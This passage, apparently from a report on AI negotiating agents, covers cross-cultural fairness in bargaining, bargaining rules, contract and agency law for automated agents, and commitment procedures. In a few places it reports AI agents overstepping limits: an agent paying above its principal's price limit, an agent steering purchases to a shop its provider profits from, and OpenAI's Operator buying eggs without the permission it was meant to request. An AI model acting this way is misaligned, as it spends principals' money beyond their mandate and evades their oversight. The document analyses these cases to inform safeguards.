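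Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen's pooled results, mostly from industrialised countries, suggest that regions differ mainly in responders' refusals, since proposers' behaviour did not vary by region. With one exception, the cultural traits that Hofstede and others had measured did not explain the differences. These comparisons rest on limited evidence, since 28 of the 75 results came from the United States and most other countries supplied only a few. Individual studies also conflict. Oosterbeek and colleagues note that Roth's team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, a 1999 study found the reverse, and a comparison of Vienna with Kyoto found no difference. Studies typically sampled only one city per country, although Pittsburgh may differ from New York as much as from Jerusalem.

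A later synthesis, *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology* (Marini and Ulivieri, 2024), reports that a country's individualism does predict results in several experimental games. The sharing game it covers is the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, so its results don't bear on rejected offers.

The distinction between offers and refusals affects what an agent should offer. Suppose the buyer's agent can make one final offer. At $79, the buyer would gain $21 and the seller $9, or 30% of the total gain. At $85, the buyer would gain $15, and the seller would almost certainly accept. The lower offer is better on average only if sellers accept it more than 15/21 of the time, or about 71%. If sellers in one trade accept such offers 80% of the time and sellers in another 60%, the agent should offer $79 in the first trade and $85 in the second. The agent needs records of refusals to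 tell the two trades apart, because buyers' usual offers could be the same in both.

The ultimatum game also differs from a sale in that the responder knows the size of the sum being divided. A seller who receives $79 does not know that the buyer would have paid $100, and can only judge the price against something visible, such as last year's price or its own costs. Percentages from the laboratory therefore apply poorly to haggling, though hagglers are probably just as willing to reject an insulting offer.

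### Whether the stronger side should take more

In *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior?*, Buchan, Croson and Johnson (2004) asked people what they thought was fair and compared the answers with how they bargained. In their version of the ultimatum game, 168 students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo played ten rounds as buyers or sellers, with a new partner each time. The buyer offered the seller part of $10, or the equivalent in yen, and the seller wrote down the least they would accept. In half the groups, the buyer had an outside option worth $2 if there was no deal. The figures below are the seller's part of the $10.

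| Group | Called fair, equal power | Called fair, stronger buyer | Actual, equal power | Actual, stronger buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American buyers' offers | $4.49 | $3.83 | $4.48 | $4.00 |
| American sellers' demands | $4.68 | $4.17 | $3.85 | $3.33 |
| Japanese buyers' offers | $4.76 | $5.18 | $5.08 | $4.58 |
| Japanese sellers' demands | $4.50 | $4.97 | $3.90 | $4.36 |

The Americans thought a stronger buyer could fairly keep more, while the Japanese thought a stronger buyer should give more. Buchan and colleagues connect the Japanese view with *amae*, a norm that makes the powerful partly responsible for the welfare of the weak.

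People followed these beliefs when doing so benefited them. Beliefs and behaviour were correlated among American buyers (0.47) and Japanese sellers (0.45), whose ideas of fairness favoured their own side. The correlations for American sellers (0.26) and Japanese buyers (−0.19) were not significant. Japanese buyers with an outside option thought it fair to give 42 cents more than Japanese buyers without one did, but they actually gave 50 cents less. American buyers held the opposite belief about power, yet those with an outside option gave 49 cents less than those without one, which is almost the same difference.

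Buchan and colleagues asked participants about fairness after the bargaining, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had done. The researchers reply that such adjustments would have produced a positive correlation in all four groups.

No Americans bargained with Japanese participants in the experiment, but the results allow a rough forecast of how they would do. When the buyer has the stronger position, the average American offer of $4.00 is below the average Japanese demand of $4.36. If offers and demands are normally distributed with the reported spreads, about 60% of pairs with an American buyer and a Japanese seller would end without a deal. With a Japanese buyer and an American seller, about 15% would. The figures for pairs from the same country are about 33% for Americans and 40% for Japanese. A mismatch of norms can therefore make a deal more or less likely, depending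 on who is buying and who is selling. The Japanese figure also shows that two sides can agree about what is fair and still fail to reach a deal, because the buyers did not act on the belief they shared with the sellers.

People also tend to think that whatever benefits them is fair. In *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation* (2002), Michele Gelfand and her colleagues found this bias to be stronger among Americans than among Japanese. The beliefs in the table fit that result. Averaged over the two conditions, American sellers thought the seller should get 27 cents more than American buyers thought the seller should, while Japanese sellers named 24 cents less than Japanese buyers did. The difference between the countries is about twice its standard error. The comparison is imperfect because buyers judged an offer and sellers judged a minimum demand.

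For a principal's agent, the bias means that a sincere statement of what is fair may still be a bargaining position.

### One division, several defensible answers

Even impartial people can disagree about a division. Suppose two firms can share a machine for 100 hours, and each hour is worth one unit to whichever firm uses it. The second firm has only 40 hours of work. If they can't agree, neither gets the machine. Let x be the first firm's hours and y the second's, so that:

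x + y ≤ 100 and y ≤ 40

Economists have proposed several rules for problems like this. The mathematician John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two gains, x × y. If the firms use every hour, x is 100 − y and the product is (100 − y) × y. This rises until y reaches 50, but the second firm can use only 40, so the solution gives it 40 and the first firm 60, for a product of 2,400.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The first firm could use all 100 hours and the second could use 40, so the first must get 2.5 times as many hours as the second. Dividing the 100 hours in that ratio gives the first firm about 71.4 hours and the second about 28.6, which is about 71.4% of each firm's maximum.

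Strict equality requires x = y. The largest equal division is 40 each, which leaves 20 hours unused.

| Rule | First firm | Second firm | Unused | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 | 40 | 0 | Options that neither side would choose should not affect the result |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 71.4 | 28.6 | 0 | A firm with more use for the machine has a larger claim |
| Strict equality | 40 | 40 | 20 | Neither firm should gain more than the other |

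Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash differ over whether hours a firm could use but doesn't receive should affect the division. If the second firm's workload rose from 50 hours to 100, Nash's rule would still give each firm 50 hours, while Kalai-Smorodinsky would raise the second firm's share from 33.3 hours to 50. Strict equality can leave both firms with 40 hours even when one could have 60 without taking any from the other. Many formal versions therefore rule out wasteful divisions and choose the most equal of the rest, which here is 60 and 40, the same as Nash's.

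Suppose the first firm's agent insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second firm's agent on Nash. They demand 71.4 and 40 hours, which add up to 111.4, so both firms get nothing. Each agent can give a respectable reason for its demand, but by trying for another 11.4 hours, the first has lost the 60 it could have had and the second has lost 28.6. Insisting is better for the first firm than accepting 60 only if the chance that the other side gives way is above 84% (60/71.4), and for the second firm than accepting 28.6 only if that chance is above 71% (28.6/40).

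The rules can also describe what people believe is fair. In Buchan and colleagues' game, a buyer with a $2 outside option could get that amount without a deal, so only money above $2 counts as the buyer's gain. Nash's rule splits the remaining $8 equally, giving the seller $4.00. American buyers offered that amount on average, and both American groups called a similar amount fair. The Japanese answers, near $5, fit a different rule, in which the outside option doesn't increase the buyer's share.

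In the component sale, by contrast, all of these rules give a price of $85, because each dollar the seller gives up goes to the buyer. A dispute there must come from something the rules leave out, such as the seller's size or a twenty-year relationship.

### Agents that learned different standards

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when developers train agents separately and the agents learn different standards. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Someone who wants the highest total prefers B, which gives 5 rather than 4, while someone who cares most about the worse-off player prefers S. Tossing a coin to decide between B and S gives the players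 averages of 3 and 1.5, which satisfies Nash's rule of maximizing the product of their payoffs.

The researchers trained agents by trial and error and then paired agents that had never met. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strangers usually cooperated. In games like the one with B and S, strangers that had learned the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and strangers that had learned different standards did much worse. In a more complicated game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to follow another fair standard as cheating, and punished it.

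To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. When its partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent checks whether another fair standard explains the behaviour. If so, the agent picks a new standard at random from its own set; otherwise, it punishes the partner. In the B and S game, the agents then failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standards in common.

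These were small programs in simple games, and each knew exactly what the other stood to gain. A purchasing agent rarely has that information, so it will find it much harder to tell an unfamiliar standard of fairness from greed. Still, language-model agents could easily make the same mistake as the programs in the experiment, since a demand for 71.4 hours looks greedy to anyone who knows only Nash's rule.

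### Ways around the impasse

Accepting more than one standard of fairness would help the two firms reach a deal. If both agents accept Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky and draw one at random each round, they match half the time, and the chance that they still disagree after four rounds is 1 in 16. If only the first firm's agent is flexible and the other accepts only Nash, they reach a deal just as quickly, but always on Nash's terms. The first firm then gets 60 hours instead of a possible 71.4. Stastny and colleagues regard this as a basic tradeoff, in which an agent that is more open to other standards fails less often but is easier to exploit.

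The agents could instead agree on a procedure before either knows which answer it will favour. They might toss a coin between the two rules, which gives the first firm 65.7 hours on average and the second 34.3. Each side would then have a reason to nominate the most extreme standard it can find, so the agents also need a test of which standards may enter the draw. One test in the literature is impartiality, meaning that a rule must give the same answer if the two parties swap names, which excludes "my principal gets 90%". Another is that the rule must not waste anything, which excludes strict equality. The agents may disagree about the procedure as well, but people often find it easier to accept a coin toss than the other side's idea of justice.

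A marketplace could also impose one rule on everybody that is neutral between the firms, but it would still have to choose the rule, and that choice shifts 11.4 hours between them. It should also consider whether each rule gives firms a reason to lie. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the second firm could claim to have 67 hours of work and receive 40 hours instead of 28.6. Under Nash's rule, it already receives the 40 hours it can use, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

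Changing the deal can remove the disagreement. If the firms can pay each other and an hour is worth $1 to either, the first could use 60 hours, the second 40, and the first could pay the second $10. Each firm would then gain $50, which is the division that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and strict equality rules would all give. The first firm has a reason to resist, because without a payment it would get 60 hours or more under either of the rules that waste nothing. But an agent facing an impasse should at least look for a payment or another issue that makes the two sides' positions more alike.

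### Negotiating values before prices

Some researchers have tried to settle differences over values directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained one agent for each of eight countries on answers to the World Values Survey, and had pairs of agents negotiate over contested social questions. The agents exchange guidelines, which are short statements of principle with reasons, and score each one by:

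U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency measures how similar a guideline is to the agent's original position, and acceptance measures how similar it is to the other agent's guidelines. Novelty rewards an agent for not repeating itself. Software calculates all three by comparing numerical representations of the text. In each round, the method weights the existing guidelines so that neither agent would want to change the weighting alone. Each agent then looks for a new guideline that would raise its score, and the process ends when neither finds one.

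The method scored 84% on a measure of mutual acceptance, compared with about 40% for a debate and for a simpler form of consultation. The agents also kept slightly more of their original values, 56% against 50%. In that earlier version, "acceptance" meant that each model assigned the other's text a higher probability, not that any person had accepted it. Zhang and colleagues published a revised version at the ACL conference in 2026. They also report large-scale human studies and find that the method's results are better and more balanced than those of the alternatives.

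This is a promising way to draft common principles, but it would be a poor way to divide $30. Similarly worded statements can have opposite meanings, such as "old customers should pay less" and "old customers should pay more". The name may also mislead, because "Nash" here refers to a Nash equilibrium, not to Nash's rule for dividing gains. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, but the split can still be very unequal. If each firm names the hours it wants and gets them whenever the two demands fit within the total, a split of 95 and 5 is also an equilibrium.

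Two principals who agree that loyalty deserves a reward would still have to decide whether it should be $1 or $5 a unit. Each of Zhang and colleagues' agents also represents a whole country's answers, so a principal would need to replace it with one that reflects their own views.

### How models divide, and how people treat them

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people. In the study, 216 people in the United States traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each person knew only their own values for the chips. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with language models and with "Bayesian" agents, which estimate other players' values and propose the trade with the best expected gain. In the medium-difficulty game, people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and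 GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%, depending on the difficulty.

People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed some trades that would have left them worse off. Other models usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused.

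Players seem to have treated one chip for one chip as fair because they could see how many chips changed hands but not what each other gained, much as a seller judges a price against last year's. The chips were worth from 10 cents to a dollar, and in one game a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine chips for nine.

The models' generosity would be dangerous in a mixed market. Each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so a model's concession went to another generous model. A tougher counterpart would have kept the concession and given nothing back. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well bargain differently, but a principal should check an agent's concessions as well as its total profit.

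People may also treat a software agent less generously than they would treat its principal. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The players could make up to three offers in turn, and delay reduced the value of the points, by 40% a stage for whoever went first and by 60% for the other. If both cared only about points, the first player should offer 16. (In the last stage the first player could demand everything, worth 36 at the start. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 in the middle stage, keeping 40, which is worth 16 at the start.)

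Almost nobody offered so little. People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people and 9 of 130 to the AI. The AI offered 40 nearly every time.

People accepted 85.3% of offers below 50 from other people and 86.0% of those from the AI, so they did not hold the AI to a stricter standard. In a third group, the AI's earnings could determine what another participant was paid, and acceptance rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues conclude that people regain some concern for fairness when a real person has a stake in the AI's earnings. However, the researchers had told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought the points could come back to them. Each group also had only 26 people, and the main test treated each person's repeated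 decisions as independent.

People's own offers stayed at 38.3 and were not significantly more generous when the AI had a human beneficiary. An agent that names its principal may therefore get its proposals accepted more often without receiving better ones. Other results conflict with the Osaka finding on refusals. In an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, for example, people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. The Osaka participants all came from one university's pool, so it is unknown whether people elsewhere distinguish in the same way between software and the person it represents.

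### Whose standard a loyal agent should apply

The principal's standard of fairness should arguably govern, because the principal gave the agent its authority and pays for the result. If an agent concedes more because its model learned to be agreeable, it is spending the principal's money according to the developer's idea of fairness. The principal can also change a mandate that turns out badly, but the counterpart can't correct an agent that has misunderstood the counterpart's views.

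But principals may not follow the standard of fairness they state. In Buchan and colleagues' experiment, 55% of the Japanese buyers with an outside option offered less than they called fair, and 65% of American sellers facing such a buyer demanded more than they called fair. An agent that applied those beliefs exactly would have treated the other side better than its principal did. Some principals would be glad of this, but others would feel that the agent had given their money away. The interview should therefore ask principals what they think fairness requires and how many dollars they would give up to be fair.

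An agent has a practical reason to consider the counterpart's standard of fairness, because the counterpart may refuse a profitable deal that seems insulting. It also has a moral reason when it represents a large firm and the counterpart is a small supplier with no other customer. But the agent usually has to guess the standard, and nationality is a poor basis for the guess. Asking helps, but the answer may be self-serving. A Japanese seller who says that strong buyers should pay more may sincerely believe it and also profit from it.

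Under a shared standard, neither side's idea of fairness alone decides the outcome. The Centre for Human Progress argues that agents that serve their users faithfully can still produce outcomes nobody wanted. It suggests contractualism as one way to judge these outcomes, which ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to, but its project has not yet tested this on agents. Contractualism would rule out a deal between two firms at the expense of a third, while the two firms' own standards might not. It helps less with the machine, because reasonable people could agree to either 60 hours or 71.4.

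The most workable arrangement is probably for the agent to start from the principal's standard of fairness and be allowed a limited move towards another. The buyer's agent would propose an even split, and would consider a different rule if that rule would also apply to the seller with the positions reversed. "The larger firm should give more" passes this test because the seller would owe the same to a customer smaller than itself, but "suppliers should always get two-thirds" fails. Since the American and Japanese views about power both pass, the principal also has to set a limit on how far the agent may move, such as $3 a unit.

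The agent doesn't know the seller's minimum, so it can't calculate an even split for certain. It therefore needs the principal to state, as a price, how far it may go for the sake of fairness. If the principal's best estimate of an even split is $85, for example, that limit may be $88. Whether to accept $90 from a seller who will go no lower is a separate question. The agent can accept that price without agreeing that it is fair, because it still leaves the buyer $10 better off than no deal.

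## Making and reading commitments

Even when both agents can accept $85, one of them still has to say yes, and the two principals may disagree about whether that yes is final. Some negotiators see even a signed contract as the start of a relationship in which either side may ask for changes.

### What a yes can mean

Guides for business travellers often warn that *hai*, the Japanese word for "yes", may mean only that the listener is following. Only practitioners' anecdotes link this to failed deals, and English speakers also say "right" and "okay" while they listen. An agent can cause the same confusion between acknowledging and agreeing if its model tends to open written replies with "Understood, $85".

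Some experimental evidence suggests that people from different cultures differ in how firmly they hold others to their word. In *The Impact of Culture on Reactions to Promise Breaches* (2018), Friedman, Hong and colleagues had people read about someone who broke a promise. Americans lowered their opinion of that person's integrity more readily than Indians, Koreans and Taiwanese did. The Asian participants may have read the same words as a weaker promise, or they may have been more forgiving. The experiments used written scenarios, so they do not show how negotiators react when their own money is at stake.

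Parties may also differ over whether a settled issue stays settled. Trainers often say that Americans close issues one at a time, while Chinese and Japanese negotiators keep everything open until the end. This claim, too, rests mostly on experience. Research on how East Asian negotiators use offers to exchange information is related, but it does not establish when they consider an issue closed. In the component sale, if the agents settle on normal delivery first and treat that as final, they can no longer make the trade that adds $5 a unit to the joint gain.

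For *Ten Ways That Culture Affects Negotiating Style* (1998), Jeswald Salacuse asked people from 12 countries whether their goal in a negotiation was a contract or a relationship. Among the Spanish respondents, 74% chose a contract, compared with 54% of the Americans and 33% of the Indians. Some national groups had only about ten members, and a stated goal does not show whether someone would reopen a signed deal. The claim that Chinese negotiators reopen signed deals draws heavily on Lucian Pye's *Chinese Commercial Negotiating Style* (1982). Pye's book relied on interviews with their foreign counterparts, so it reflects only one side's recollections from the first years of China's opening to trade.

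Americans can be just as relaxed about contracts. Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) and found that firms often adjusted orders and settled disputes without referring to the contract. One manufacturer found that 60% to 75% of the orders it examined, depending on the year, had never become legally binding contracts, because its terms and the customer's did not match.

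Evidence on withdrawn concessions is thinner still. Practitioners describe some negotiators as treating a withdrawal as a normal move and others as treating it as bad faith, but these anecdotes don't show how common either view is. An agent should at least check that a withdrawal has occurred. A seller who moves from $101 with late delivery to $108 with normal delivery has changed the package and may not have withdrawn a concession. If the price rises while the other terms stay the same, the seller has withdrawn one, and the agent should ask what changed before accusing the seller of bad faith.

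### When words become a contract

In most legal systems, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and what a negotiator privately meant does not always determine whether either was made. The UN convention on international sales of goods (CISG) governs many cross-border sales between businesses. The status table from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2026) lists China, Japan, Germany and Brazil as parties, but not India or Indonesia.

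Under the CISG, a statement has the meaning its sender intended if the recipient knew that intention or could not have missed it. Otherwise, it has the meaning a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have given it. Previous dealings and trade usages count as evidence of that meaning, so a bargaining norm can affect whether a contract exists. Silence alone is not acceptance, and a reply that changes the price, quantity or delivery date is normally a counteroffer.

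Local rules can add requirements. In the United States, a sale of goods for $500 or more is usually unenforceable without a signed record that states the quantity. Two emails that agree on a price for "components" without stating a quantity could fail this test, even though electronic signatures are valid.

An expiry date can also be ambiguous. "Valid until Friday" may mean that the offer lapses on Friday, or that the sender promises not to withdraw it before then. Under the CISG, an offer with a fixed time for acceptance can be irrevocable, while the traditional common-law rule lets a sender withdraw an offer at any time before acceptance, unless the other side has paid to keep it open. An agent should therefore state when the offer expires and whether it may withdraw the offer earlier.

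### Liability for breaking off talks

In some legal systems, including those of Germany, France and Italy, a party can owe compensation for wrongful conduct in negotiations even though no contract exists. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules that parties or arbitrators can choose to apply, also recognise this liability. Under Article 2.1.15, parties are free to negotiate and do not owe damages merely for failing to agree, but a party that negotiates or breaks off negotiations in bad faith must pay for the losses it causes. Negotiating with no intention of reaching a deal is one example of bad faith. English law gives much less protection, and in *Walford v Miles* (1992) the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith.

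Suppose the buyer's agent keeps implying that an order is certain, the seller spends $2,000 on tooling as a result, and the buyer then backs out. If a court finds bad faith, the seller may recover the $2,000. It would usually not recover the $7,500 profit it hoped to make from selling 500 units at $85, and French law expressly excludes such lost profit.

A buyer could use an AI agent to negotiate in bad faith with 50 suppliers for weeks, just to collect prices, at almost no cost to itself. The buyer's instructions to the agent might then become evidence of what it intended. The buyer could collect prices with far less risk by requesting quotations and stating openly that it might not place an order.

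### Whose act an agent's message is

The main US rules on contracts made by software come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* and Mondaq's *Enactment of the Digital Assets Amendments*. New York has its own statute on electronic records, and the federal E-SIGN Act also applies there.

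The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* states that two electronic agents can form a contract under UETA even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic message is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, including an act performed through software. If a firm programs a computer to reorder parts when stock runs low, the order is the firm's. UETA does not settle whether a particular message was an acceptance, which still depends on the circumstances and ordinary contract law.

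UNCITRAL (2024) addressed the same problem internationally in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the software's actions. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions to a person. Without one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's accompanying guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, and what is customary in the trade. The guide treats liability as a separate question that other law determines.

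Article 8 is an optional exception for unexpected actions by an automated system. The other side may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the seller's agent offers components at $8.50 instead of $85, the buyer should suspect a mistake. But if the agent offers $75 because it misread its instructions, the price looks normal and the exception probably does not apply. Article 8 therefore gives little protection when different bargaining norms lead to a mistaken but plausible offer.

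A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote, and a stocktaking note by UNCITRAL (2026) lists the Model Law among UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce. UNCITRAL's status table of September 2026 has no column for the Model Law, so it records no enactments, though a country may have used the law without appearing there. The Commonwealth has a separate model law on digital trade that also covers automated contracting. The Cambridge International Law Journal reports that St Kitts and Nevis was the first member to begin adopting the Commonwealth law, with a consultation in November 2025.

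### What the agent may promise

Attribution determines who is responsible for a message. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, adds rules about what the representative may do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against applying those rules directly to software, which cannot consent to a relationship or fear a penalty. They use agency law to specify the harms that developers should prevent.

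A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever the agent reasonably believes the request implies. If someone asks an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., the assistant probably may choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. If the request set an explicit limit of $100, the same choice would exceed the assistant's authority. Riedl and Desai note in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent would then have to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no money of its own. If it agrees to pay $104 per unit for 500 units when the limit is $100, the buyer may have to pay the extra $2,000 and then try to recover it from the agent's provider.

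The seller may be able to enforce the $104 price because of apparent authority, which arises when the principal's conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that an agent may make the deal. A secret limit does not protect a buyer who has presented its agent as able to place orders. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, point out that counterparts rarely know the user's instructions, so they rely on what they can see. The buyer could also ratify the deal by approving it afterwards. Stern and Greenwood add that the company operating the software may itself be the customer's legal agent, with duties of its own, depending on the company's terms and how the service works.

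One of those duties is loyalty. Desai and Riedl give the example of an AI agent that buys a record player for $350 when an identical one costs $300 elsewhere, because its provider has an arrangement with the more expensive shop. The purchase is within the user's $450 limit, so checking only the price would not reveal the conflict of interest. A provider that earns a commission on completed sales has a similar reason to prefer a quick agreement. Principals should ask how the provider earns its money and whether the provider's instructions can override their own.

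The third party also needs to know who will perform the contract. When a human agent conceals the principal's existence or identity, the agent normally becomes a party to the contract too, so the third party has somebody to hold responsible. Software cannot fill that role, so a negotiating agent should name its principal before it sends anything binding. According to Desai and Riedl, agency law does not require anyone to disclose that an AI is acting, although other laws may. They favour disclosure anyway, because it lets a business decide whether to deal with such software.

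### A procedure for commitments

The agents can avoid much of this uncertainty by attaching one of three labels to every message about terms.

| Label | What the sender commits to | What the message must include |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing yet | The terms under discussion |
| Conditional | The stated terms, if a named condition is met | The condition, who decides whether it is met, and a deadline |
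| Binding | The stated terms, if the other side accepts in time | All the terms, the expiry, and any grounds for reopening |

Agents can label their messages as exploratory or binding, much as lawyers in England have long headed letters "subject to contract". The parties should agree on what the labels mean before they exchange prices, and should say whether each issue closes separately or only as part of the whole package. If the counterpart does not use labels, the agent should treat an unclear yes as exploratory. It should avoid sending an unclear yes itself, because the counterpart could reasonably take it as binding. Whatever the messages said, a court may find a contract if the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays for them.

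Before accepting, the agent restates the full terms, including the quantity, price, delivery date, payment terms and the names of both principals. It then waits for the other side to confirm the same version. Ordinary software can compare the two copies field by field.

The agreement should also specify when either side may ask to reopen it. For example, the parties might review the price if the cost of a named metal changes by more than 10%. The UNIDROIT Principles allow a party to request renegotiation after events that fundamentally upset the balance of a contract, but a modest rise in costs would not normally qualify. An explicit clause helps both principals who expect flexibility and those who expect finality, because they know in advance which requests are legitimate.

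An agent also needs a limit on the total it offers to buy, which a human buyer might take for granted. If it sends 20 suppliers binding offers for 500 units each and all of them accept, its principal has bought 10,000 units. Software should count every unexpired binding offer towards this limit.

Finally, the agent asks its principal before making any commitment that exceeds a set threshold or includes a term the mandate does not cover. Desai and Riedl distinguish asking for clarification at the start from asking for confirmation just before acting. They describe how OpenAI's Operator, which was supposed to request permission for significant actions, bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. Confirming every small step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They suggest that before a step that is hard to reverse, the agent explain what it intends to do and why, so that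 the user can correct a misunderstanding.

### "We can work with $85"

Suppose the seller is asking $92 and the buyer's agent writes, "Would $85 be possible for the 500 units?" The seller's agent replies, "We can work with $85." The buyer's agent records a deal at $85 for delivery on the 15th and turns away another supplier. The seller's agent meant that the seller could accept $85 if delivery could be on the 29th.

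Two days later, the seller sends an order form with the later date. The buyer's agent interprets this as a withdrawn concession, and the seller's agent interprets the buyer's complaint as an attempt to invent a promise. If the negotiation ends there, the principals lose the $35 a unit that late delivery would have created, or $17,500 in total.

They may also disagree about whether a contract exists. If every earlier message was based on delivery on the 15th, a reasonable reader might take the seller's reply as acceptance of that date. The seller would then gain $15 a unit instead of the $23 it expected. The seller could not easily rely on Article 8, even in a country that had enacted it, because nothing about the reply would have alerted the buyer to a mistake.

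The seller's reply has no label, so under the procedure the buyer's agent records it as exploratory and keeps the other supplier waiting. The agent then sends a binding offer: 500 units at $85, delivery on the 15th, payment within 30 days, open until 5 p.m. on Friday in the seller's time zone. The seller answers that it can meet that price only with delivery on the 29th. Confirming the full terms has exposed the error before either side relied on it. If the seller had labelled its first reply "conditional on delivery on the 29th", the buyer's agent would have found the error one message earlier.

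The buyer's agent can now offer $81 for the later date, which would give the buyer $16 a unit and the seller $19. The total is within the agent's mandate, so the agent does not need to consult the purchasing manager.

### What confirmation costs

Someone who regards their word as enough may take a request for written confirmation as distrust. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Malhotra and Murnighan found in experiments that binding contracts can hinder the growth of trust, because people attribute the other side's cooperation to the contract instead of to goodwill. Confirming an order's details is much milder than imposing penalties, so its effect on trust may be smaller. The agent can also give a practical reason for asking, such as the warehouse needing the date. With a supplier of twenty years, the usual purchase order may be enough confirmation.

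The cost of asking the principal depends heavily on what happens during the wait. Suppose a manager's check takes $25 of time and catches every error, one commitment in 200 contains an error, and an error costs a tenth of the order's value. At $85 a unit, a check saves about 4 cents a unit on average, so it pays for itself on orders above 588 units, or about $50,000. But if one seller in 25 leaves during the wait, the buyer loses 4% of its expected gain of $15 a unit, or 60 cents. The check then costs more than it saves at any order size. Requiring a check on orders above a set value is therefore most useful when the seller will hold its offer open, or when one bad order could ruin the principal.

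Often referring decisions back to the principal also makes the agent's promises less valuable. If the seller agrees to $85 and the buyer's agent then consults its principal and asks for $83, the seller will probably hold back a few dollars next time. The agent should consult its principal before it says yes, and should tell the counterpart early which decisions it cannot make alone. The principal should honour any agreement the agent makes within its limits, even if a better offer arrives later.

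## Adapting to the counterpart without exploiting it or being exploited

A buyer who orders components every month learns which sellers deliver on time and which will lower their prices under pressure. Its agent can learn this too, and use it to make better offers or to take advantage of sellers who trust it. Two experiments from 2011 and 2012 let software agents adapt to people in several countries, in a game where either side could break its promises. Neither agent used a language model or exchanged any text, so the results depend only on what each side offered and delivered.

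### A game with no binding agreements

Both agents played Colored Trails, a board game that researchers built to study decisions in groups of people and software. Each player starts with 24 coloured chips, eight steps from a goal square, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. In some games, each player has the chips that the other still needs to reach the goal. In others, only one player can reach it alone.

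In each round, one player proposes a swap and the other accepts or refuses. Both then choose which chips to send, at the same time and without seeing the other's choice. They can send everything they promised, part of it or nothing. Each may then move one square. The game ends when somebody reaches the goal or a player has gone three rounds without moving. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and loses 10 for each square still to go.

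The researchers measured reliability, the share of what a party promised that it then delivers, by its value to the recipient:

reliability = (recipient's score with the chips actually sent) / (recipient's score with all the chips promised)

Suppose one player lacks the chips for the last three squares and the other promises to send them. If all three chips arrive, the recipient reaches the goal with 19 left over and scores 195. If only two arrive, it stops one square short and scores 85, so the sender's reliability is 85/195, or 0.44, even though it sent two-thirds of the chips. If the sender delivers nothing, the formula still gives 0.33, because the recipient's own chips count in both scores. Some of the published figures are close to zero, so the researchers may not have applied the formula exactly as printed. The figures are safer for comparing players within an experiment than as literal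 shares of promised chips delivered.

### An agent that did not know the country

*An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent called PURB (Personality Utility Rule Based). PURB had no data on how people in any country would respond, or on where its counterpart was. It tracked how reliable each person was and how often they offered more chips than they asked for. When it compared possible moves, it counted the person's score as well as its own, and gave their score more weight the more cooperative they had been.

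Rules then narrowed PURB's choices. It kept its first promise in full, partly because earlier research had found that a breach at the start of a relationship does lasting damage. After that, it kept its promises in full to people it rated highly reliable and sent nothing to those it rated unreliable. For people in between, its decision depended on which side needed the other.

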